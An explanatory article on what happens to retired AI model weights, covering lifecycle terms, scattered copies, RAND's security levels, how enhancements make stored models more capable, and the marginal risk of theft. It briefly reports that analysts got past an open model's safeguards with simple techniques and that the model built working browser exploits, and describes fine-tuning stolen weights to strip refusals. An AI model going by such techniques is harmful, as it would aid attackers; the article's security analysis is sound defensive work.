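# Keeping, protecting or deleting the weights of retired AI models

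## What happens to a model's weights when it is retired?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the model produces useful text, and from then on they determine how it behaves. When a user types a question, software turns the words into numbers, combines those with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into words. Answering questions does not change the weights. Companies regularly withdraw older models, but the file usually still exists afterwards. The developer must then decide whether to keep it, how heavily to guard it and when, if ever, to delete it.

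Engineers call a saved copy of the weights a checkpoint. They save checkpoints throughout training, partly so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails, and the model that customers use is one of many checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint typically holds the base model, which has learned to continue text and little else. Later checkpoints are saved after further training has taught the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

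### Why holding the file is enough

Weights cost far more to produce than to use. The American nonprofit research organization RAND made this comparison in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study based on interviews with about thirty security and AI specialists. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

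Anyone who runs the weights outside the developer's systems does so without most of the developer's safeguards. Filtering requests and answers, reviewing logs and closing abusive accounts all happen on the developer's machines. The model's trained tendency to refuse some requests is stored in the weights, so it remains in any copy. But whoever holds the copy can change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, can weaken or remove the refusals or teach the model something new.

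Developers also cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that was among the strongest of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

### Deprecation, retirement, archiving and deletion

Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired on a certain date, and the model still works until then. After retirement, the model is no longer in service and requests to it fail. Archiving means keeping the weights in long-term storage, and deletion means destroying them. Companies publish deprecation and retirement dates because these steps affect customers. Outsiders normally don't see archiving or deletion, which affect only the weight files.

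Companies use slightly different terms for the stages of a model's life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classes models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, while OpenAI uses active, deprecated and shutdown. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. Its *Model lifecycle* uses "legacy" for a model that already has an end date, which Anthropic would call deprecated. None of these classifications shows whether a model's weights are stored or deleted.

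A model's weights can stay in use long after its official retirement. Anthropic told developers on January 21, 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, and did so on July 21. But in early November 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* still listed the model as in service in five regions. Service was due to end on November 13 in Mumbai, Singapore, London and São Paulo, and on November 27 in Canada. A model can run only on machines that hold its weights, so working copies stayed in use for more than fifteen months after the official retirement. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Claude 3 Sonnet's weights should therefore be in an archive now, with no deletion planned.

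Developers can also retire a model in stages or reverse its retirement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying subscribers asked for more time with it. This was possible only because the weights still existed. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, but kept it available through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the end date for the earliest API version, and OpenAI has since scheduled two later versions to end on January 14, 2027.

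### Where the copies are

RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and the premises of another organization that runs the model itself. An archive of retired models is not on that list, but a retired model may have left copies in all five. An inventory for a large commercial model could include:

- The released checkpoint, on each group of machines that served it.
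- Earlier checkpoints from training, among them the base model, which never learned to refuse anything.
- Dated versions. OpenAI's retirement notices name at least five for GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo.
- Versions that customers fine-tuned. OpenAI shuts these down on the same schedule as the model underneath. Some fine-tuning methods produce a complete new set of weights. Others save only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original.
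- Researchers' working copies. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expects companies to pull them back into data centers.
- Backups, which can survive the deletion of the original if nobody remembers them.
- Copies at cloud partners. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, AWS follows OpenAI's terms.
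- Copies on a customer's own computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. OpenAI's API is due to drop o3 on December 11, 2026, but switching off a public service does not in itself touch a copy on a classified machine.

The length of the list matters because a thief needs only one copy. RAND catalogs 38 methods of attack, including the use of additional, less secure copies, and warns that such a copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensively secure system. A well-guarded archive therefore gives little protection until the developer has found the other copies and removed or guarded them.

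### How quickly models retire

Anthropic retired nineteen model versions between November 6, 2024 and August 5, 2026, and scheduled a twentieth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for November 30. Eight of the twenty retirements fall in 2026. OpenAI shut down more than a dozen versions on July 23, 2026, many of them specialized variants for coding, search or audio. Google Cloud planned exactly one year of service for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table measures each model's service from the date in its version name or, for Gemini, from its release.

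| Model | Starting date | End of service | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | September 24, 2024 | September 24, 2025 (planned) | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 20 |
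| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |

Companies sometimes retire models at short notice. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models but sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Companies retire models mainly because of cost. According to Anthropic, the expense and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Storing a retired model's weights is a far smaller burden. Archives therefore fill up quickly, and many of the models in them are only a year or two old.

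### What developers disclose about the stored file

Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is unusually explicit. OpenAI's deprecation page lists shutdown dates, replacements and notice periods, but has no entry for storage or deletion. OpenAI does offer some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which requires keeping at least some weights, but the page doesn't specify which ones or for how long. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer asked the company to disclose whether it would preserve GPT-4o's weights or permanently delete them, but did not ask for access to them.

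Google Cloud defines a Gemini model's retirement date as the last day the model is available. This definition covers when customers lose access, but not whether Google DeepMind, which develops the models, keeps the weights.

Meta's Llama models are different because Meta released their weights for download. When AWS stopped offering the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on July 7, 2026, anyone who had already downloaded the weights still had them. Whether Meta keeps its own copy makes little difference to what an attacker can get. RAND excludes such models from its scheme on the grounds that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public.

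From the outside, a stored model and a deleted one look the same. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on vale.rocks, laments that the public can no longer run or test the model with which ChatGPT launched in 2022. That is a loss to researchers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI still has the weights. Whether weights are stored or deleted matters a great deal for security, because an attacker can only steal weights that still exist.

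### RAND's five security levels

People discussing how well a company guards its weights usually use a RAND scale that runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker a system should be able to stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
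| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
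| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states prioritize most |

RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to thwart the attackers they are meant to stop, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet attainable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The gap between SL2 and SL3 matters a good deal for an archive, because SL2 does not cover insiders, and employees with legitimate access may be able to reach old files that few colleagues monitor.

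RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also adapts the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, whereas weights are a single digital object that a company can secure.

The levels describe how well a file is protected, but they don't specify how much protection a particular model needs. For a retired model, that need can rise or fall even though the file never changes. Post-training enhancements, which are gains from better tools, prompting or fine-tuning after a model's initial training, may let someone who steals the weights in 2028 do more with them than a thief could have done in 2026. Attackers also learn new methods, so storage that once met SL3 may later fall short of it. Meanwhile, developers keep releasing new models for anyone to download, and each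 one that matches or beats the old model reduces what a thief would gain by stealing it. A developer has to judge how these changes balance out for each archived model, and revisit that judgment for as long as it keeps the file.

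## How can unchanged weights become more dangerous?

Weights are only one part of the system an attacker would run. The attacker also has to write prompts, connect tools, decide how many attempts the model gets and perhaps train it further. A stored model's exploitable capability is what a competent holder of the weights could make it do with the methods available at a given date. Those methods keep improving, so the capability can grow even if the weights don't change.

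In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed fourteen of these post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. They also argued that developers should treat any measurement of a model's dangerous abilities as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

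### Training a copy further

A thief can train a stolen copy further while the archived original stays unchanged. This further training, called fine-tuning, works the same way as the first training run. Software gives the model an example text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely.

Better training examples can greatly improve a model. Standard text cleaning used to remove mathematical symbols. Google researchers fine-tuned the company's PaLM model on a collection of scientific papers with the symbols left in. According to Davidson and colleagues, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion weights outscored the original PaLM with 540 billion on two difficult science and math tests.

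A stronger model can also write the examples. Microsoft researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large set of questions with detailed explanations, then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Orca, on the answers. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues point out that this method can't improve the strongest models of the day, because no stronger model exists to teach them. An archived model loses that protection as stronger models appear, and there are now many that could teach the best model of 2024.

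Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to produce a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules rewarded a correct final result and the requested format, and ignored how the model had reasoned. DeepSeek then computed an "advantage" for each answer:

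advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each.

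On AIME 2024, a difficult American math competition, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The model also began to write much longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this.

R1-Zero started from a raw base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so ordinary fine-tuning would have delivered part of that improvement. The base model was also recent at the time. But the method doesn't depend on the model being new, and anyone with enough computing power could start from an archived base checkpoint. The gains are probably uneven because the method needs automatic scoring. A program can check a number or run code, but it can't check whether a laboratory procedure works.

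### The same weights in better surroundings

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A few solved examples in the prompt can show the model what kind of answer the user wants. Asking it to reason step by step, which researchers call chain of thought, helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a hard problem may need more than that. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps.

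Tools make up for things the model does badly or doesn't know. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads next. Unlike a calculator, a search engine gives the model access to more information as time passes. A model whose training ended in 2024 can use one in 2028 to read four years of newer publications.

Scaffolding organizes many such steps. In the notation of the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the scaffold changes from Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁ while the weights stay fixed (θₜ₊₁ = θₜ). One early scaffold, LATS, has a model propose several actions, try them, reflect on failures and return to the more promising branches. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with only a basic prompt on a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that LATS used about 80 times as much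 computing per problem as a direct answer.

Another way to use more computing power is to generate many answers and pick one. OpenAI researchers trained a copy of a model to estimate whether a solution to a math problem was correct. They had the original model write 100 solutions and submitted the one rated most likely to be correct. With this method, a 6-billion-weight model did better than a 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI had fine-tuned in the usual way. In a coding experiment with DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 300-million-weight model with a million attempts per problem beat a 9-billion-weight model with a thousand.

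Cheaper hardware makes methods like these affordable, though it does not improve any single answer. At RAND's 2024 figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, a million attempts at one problem, each 500 tokens long, would cost up to about $2,500. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same search would cost about $250. For many tasks, price is hardly an obstacle even now, since a hundred attempts of a thousand tokens each cost about 50 cents.

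Stored weights become cheaper to run over time, but by less than figures on falling AI prices suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, after removing the decline in hardware prices. But that estimate measures the cost of reaching a given level of performance with any model, including newer and smaller ones. Someone running old weights can benefit from cheaper chips and better software for running models, but not from a more efficient design, because that would mean switching to another model.

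### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a method that adds ten points on a math test with one that adds ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted both into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
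3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a new tool does as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5. The table gives one example of each type, with Davidson and colleagues' cost estimates.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, compared with before |
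|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates; none in translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on math word problems | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A trained checker picks one of 100 solutions | Over 26 on math word problems | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
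| Better data | Orca's training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A retired model's weights could therefore be worth improving for someone who could never have afforded to train the model.

Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute an enhancement is equivalent to. They looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without it, and compared the training compute of the two. Toolformer, for instance, outperformed GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and Toolformer's underlying model about 1.5 × 10²², so the enhancement was equivalent to at least 20 times more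 training compute. In other cases, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one study, 200 times more compute added 20 percentage points, and a better way of training the checker added 8. The better training was therefore equivalent to 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8, times more compute.

The method has several weaknesses. On one math test, the straight-line assumption produced a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues found some of the numbers for that model implausibly high. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on a particular test. Researchers tend to publish comparisons that make their technique look good. Some of the larger models had too little training for their size, which made them easier to beat. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gains from chain of thought with newer models, they found smaller ones.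 They have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the collection informative. The estimates do seem to be good evidence for the order of magnitude, but a gain of 10 on one test doesn't show that a model is equivalent to one with ten times the training in every respect.

The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies improvements in training algorithms, therefore replaces the single number with a function f(C) of the compute used. A method that works better at larger scale will appear to improve over time simply because developers train larger models. A stored model's scale is fixed, so some of this apparent progress will never apply to it.

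The 2023 review does not cover reasoning training, which came later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three tests of science and math. The estimate covers only subjects with definite answers, where reasoning training works best.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

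METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried in 2024 to measure such gains in practice. It had already suggested that developers leave a safety margin for later enhancements, partly because malicious outsiders could apply those enhancements to stolen weights.

METR built agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and can act on a computer. It used three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the March 2023 version and the June 2023 update. It excluded GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base, which could have explained any improvement. It also used GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

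The simplest of METR's four scaffolds let the model run system commands and Python code. The most elaborate added a browser, file editing and other tools, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one to carry out. The agents attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, copying a simple web game or answering hard science questions using the internet. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, a limit at which more tokens no longer helped.

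With the simplest scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 points) and the June 2023 version on 30% (±6 points). The difference came from OpenAI's post-training and was about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 with METR's best scaffold. METR's own tools, prompts and action-picking model raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

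METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently fine-tuned a model to work as an agent, it is hard to make the model dramatically more capable at such work. This suggests that an archived base model has more room to improve than the released version, which already includes most of the improvements its developer could make at the time. But a thief who has both can start from the better one, so the base model's larger gains add to the danger only if it eventually becomes more capable than the released version. Reasoning training has since made that more likely, because it gives a good reason to go back to a base model and train it differently.

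METR's estimates could be wrong in either direction. It chose tasks on which agents of that period would differ and spent only a day or two prompting the base model, so its estimates may overstate OpenAI's share. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through the restricted service OpenAI offered customers, while someone with the weights could have used reinforcement learning on the whole model. METR also expected considerable room for further improvement.

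### Newer methods on fixed models

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 also kept the model the same and changed what surrounded it. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested whether an unchanged model performs better with newer scaffolding software. They ran one model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on 50 real software bugs. The share of bugs fixed did not rise significantly, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. The study covered only one product, and a sample of 50 bugs could easily miss a modest gain, but the result is evidence against the idea that a stored model becomes more capable with every software update.

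METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

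*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports the opposite for slightly newer models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did notably better in their developers' own scaffolds than in a minimal one, and searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as often. The results may differ because of the tasks or the models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed others' results for 18 models, each run in more than one scaffold, and found that the scaffold's effect varied with both task and model. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for a particular test reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, a test of research and web use, the same change of scaffold improved some models' performance and worsened others'. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues had too little data over time to say whether scaffolds are getting better.

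These differences matter for theft because a model may work best with its scaffold, the software its developer built for it. If so, Gundlach and colleagues argue, a thief needs both the weights and the scaffold to get full performance. They add that Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026, and that people discuss the security of scaffolds much less than that of weights.

Even a small change to a prompt can improve an agent's performance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two nearly identical prompts for one agent, without adapting either to the task. The altered version did better in all four comparisons on one set of puzzle games and in seven of eight on a set of mazes. On command-line tasks the effect was small and mixed. The gains required extra tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the agent did better because it used information better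 or because it worked longer.

More training on the same or a similar base has had clearer effects. The Interconnects article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes how a second round of post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while most of the original training stayed the same. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares early and final releases of DeepSeek V4, which had comparable bases. Letting the model work as a coding agent brought almost no advantage over a plain conversation in the early releases, but a clear advantage in the final ones, after much more training for coding agents. Adding elaborate structure, such as separate planners and teams of workers, often made strong models perform worse.

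This evidence suggests that someone who holds the weights can gain more from the model than a customer who uses it through an API. Both can change the prompt and the scaffold, but the evidence that this brings steady gains is weak. Only the holder can retrain the model without restriction. None of these experiments applied today's best methods to a model that had been retired for two or three years, which would be the most direct test of the danger from archived weights.

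### Where the gains stop

Researchers can combine enhancements, but the gains don't simply multiply. If they did, three methods that each matched a tenfold increase in training compute would together match a thousandfold increase. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the total is much lower for methods that improve the same task, but found few studies that measured it. They reproduce results from AlphaCode, whose developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with a billion weights. The share of coding problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Most of the improvement came from the fourth and fifth techniques. With all six, a 300-million-weight model solved 7.5% of the problems, slightly more than the billion-weight model solved without them, which corresponds to a gain of about 6 times the training compute.

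Some methods can probably give only a one-time gain. An attacker who already takes the most common of many answers may not find a much better way to vote. Other methods can bring further gains, because tools, training data and agent designs can all keep improving.

Researchers have a more basic disagreement about whether post-training adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). In the study, base models already produced correct solutions when given 128 or 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning made them much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it often failed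 to extend the range of problems they could solve, and sometimes narrowed it.

DeepSeek's formula shows why this might happen. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, each earns the average reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of the standard method but argues that a curriculum can overcome this problem and move the boundary. The limit may therefore come from the standard training method rather than the model.

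The distinction matters less for security than it may seem. An ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use to an attacker who can't tell which attempt succeeded, but reinforcement learning could make it usable. If a program can identify the successful attempts, the attacker might not need this training. A developer who tests each dangerous task only a few times could miss such an ability.

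Stronger base models do seem to have more capability to draw out. Davidson and colleagues note that chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested base models as agents before and after the same light fine-tuning, and their ranking stayed the same. Interconnects compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team, which improves one chassis a great deal over a season but still builds a new one for the next. By this reasoning, the archive's largest and most recent models deserve the most concern, and a small model from 2022 may never become dangerous, whatever anyone does with it.

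### Are the gains arriving faster?

There is no good estimate of how quickly a fixed model becomes more capable. Eli and Joel, who worked on forecasts for the risk-assessment organization SaferAI, tried to derive one by extending the 2023 review. They wanted an estimate partly because an assessment of a stolen model should include the enhancements that thieves could add later. They called their rates very rough and much of the work guesswork, and concluded that the question needed new experiments. In particular, nobody knew how well different enhancements combine or how they affect dangerous abilities, as opposed to average test scores.

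*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements were improving efficiency threefold each year. The estimate describes a leading company's progress with each year's new models. An old model might gain more slowly if some techniques work only on stronger base models.

Progress at that company has since sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment followed eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities were rising at 1.9 times the earlier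 rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With other developers' models included, the factor was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration in AI progress. That makes better methods a more likely cause, and these could also help an old model. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But its index measures new models, and part of their improvement comes from better base models, which does not improve weights already in an archive.

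The thief would also have to learn the methods. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic described as confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. A company's newest techniques may stay secret for a while, although RAND considers them harder to protect than weights. How quickly a stolen model improves therefore depends on which methods become public, which leak and which the thief can work out independently.

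AI could help with that last step. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents post-train base models on their own. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Several other agents barely improved the scores, and nearly all the resulting models scored below chance on a test of graduate-level science. So in March 2026, an attacker without expertise could not have relied on an agent to get the most out of stolen weights. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so the shortage of skilled people is probably less of an obstacle to attackers now.

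### When would a stored model cross a danger line?

Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model reaches a certain threshold of effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the gains from later enhancements. A developer retires a model at one tenth of that threshold. If the gains double every year, the model's effective compute is 2 times its starting level after one year, 4 after two and 8 after three. It reaches the threshold, at 10 times its starting level, after log 10 ÷ log 2, or about 3.3 years.

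If the total gain can never exceed 8, the same model will never get past 80% of the amount needed, however long the developer keeps it. Faster progress would only bring it to that limit sooner.

The table extends the example to other starting points and rates, with no limit on the total gain.

| Yearly gain | Model starts at one third of the line | At one tenth | At one hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
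| 1.5 times | 2.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2 times | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

With a limit of 8, only the models that start at one third of the line would cross it. A developer that plans to keep weights for many years therefore needs to know the limit more urgently than the rate. Without a limit, ten years of yearly doubling would require a safety margin of about a thousandfold, which hardly any recent model would have. The available evidence is weakest on the limit. Davidson and colleagues proposed research into whether one exists, and later results on stacking are too narrow to give a number.

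The starting point is uncertain as well. If better elicitation at retirement would have shown that the model was three times closer to the line, the 3.3 years shrink to about 1.7. Real dangers also don't begin at a single point on a scale of compute. A model could gain a factor of 50 in writing software and almost nothing in biology, so it would need a separate estimate for each. Open-weight models improve through many of the same methods in the meantime, so knowing when a stored model crosses the line isn't enough to judge how much danger its theft would add. Developers can use such a calculation to decide how soon to retest a model, but not as a substitute for the test.

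## Does an old model still matter once stronger models can be downloaded?

A stored model can grow more capable every year and still become less important, because attackers have other models to choose from. A developer needs to estimate marginal risk, which is the harm a stolen model would add beyond what attackers could already do with the models and tools available to them.

For a single kind of attack, let S stand for what an attacker could achieve with the stored model and O for what the same attacker could achieve with the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download. An attacker who has both will use the better one, so the theft adds:

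max(S, O) − O

Suppose the stored model's ability, S, is 60 on some scale, and the best open model's ability, O, is 40. Stealing the stored model would give a thief 20 points more than downloading the open one. A few years later, better tools have raised S to 65, but a new open model has raised O to 70. Stealing the stored model would now add nothing, even though it is more capable than before.

Attackers can already do a good deal without stealing a model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. Just by getting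 a victim to load a web page, an attacker could read files and steal saved passwords.

GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Someone who can download this model has little reason to break into an archive for GPT-4. For similar reasons, EU rules contain an exemption for models weaker than an open one.

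### The falling value of a fixed level of capability

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the value of stealing a model of fixed capability should fall by a factor of about 4 each year. A thief who steals weights saves the cost of training an equally good model, and Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware reduce that cost at this rate. If GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, as reported, an equivalent would cost about $20 million a year later, $5 million after two years and $1.2 million after three.

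Ord's argument assumes a future in which training compute levels off at roughly the scale of GPT-4 and further progress comes from inference, the computing a model uses while answering. A stolen model would then have cost no more to train than earlier ones, and the thief would still have to pay for inference. A thief who used the model as widely as the leading companies use theirs would spend much more on inference than they had saved on training.

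Training compute did not level off everywhere. Epoch AI's estimates are 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for GPT-4, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, although it labels the last two speculative. The argument still holds for a model already in the archive, because its training is finished, but newer models enter the archive at a higher value. If Grok 4 took 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, it would need about 2.3 more years of fourfold annual decline to become as cheap to replace.

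The cost of inference is less of an obstacle for a thief with one important target, who doesn't need to run a service for millions of people. Ord makes a similar point about regulation, noting that someone could use enormous amounts of inference on a few important tasks and get results that would normally require a much larger model. Ord's rule of thumb is that increasing inference tenfold is worth about a fivefold (10⁰·⁷) increase in training. A 10,000-fold increase in inference would be worth about 630 times as much training if the method kept working that far, but Ord notes that many methods stop improving earlier.

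Post-training enhancements would also slow the decline in value. If they had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 1.5 each year, the value of the theft would fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year (4 ÷ 1.5) rather than 4.

The larger problem is that replacement cost measures money saved, while a developer deciding how to guard an archive cares about harm. A government with its own data centers could replace an old model for less each year. A small criminal group that can't train large models at any price gets no benefit from cheaper training until someone else publishes the weights of an equivalent model, which the group can then download for free. For most attackers, then, the value of a stolen model depends on how soon an equally capable open model is released.

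### How long open models take to catch up

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025, and found that this lag had shortened over time. Most later estimates of the lag are considerably lower.

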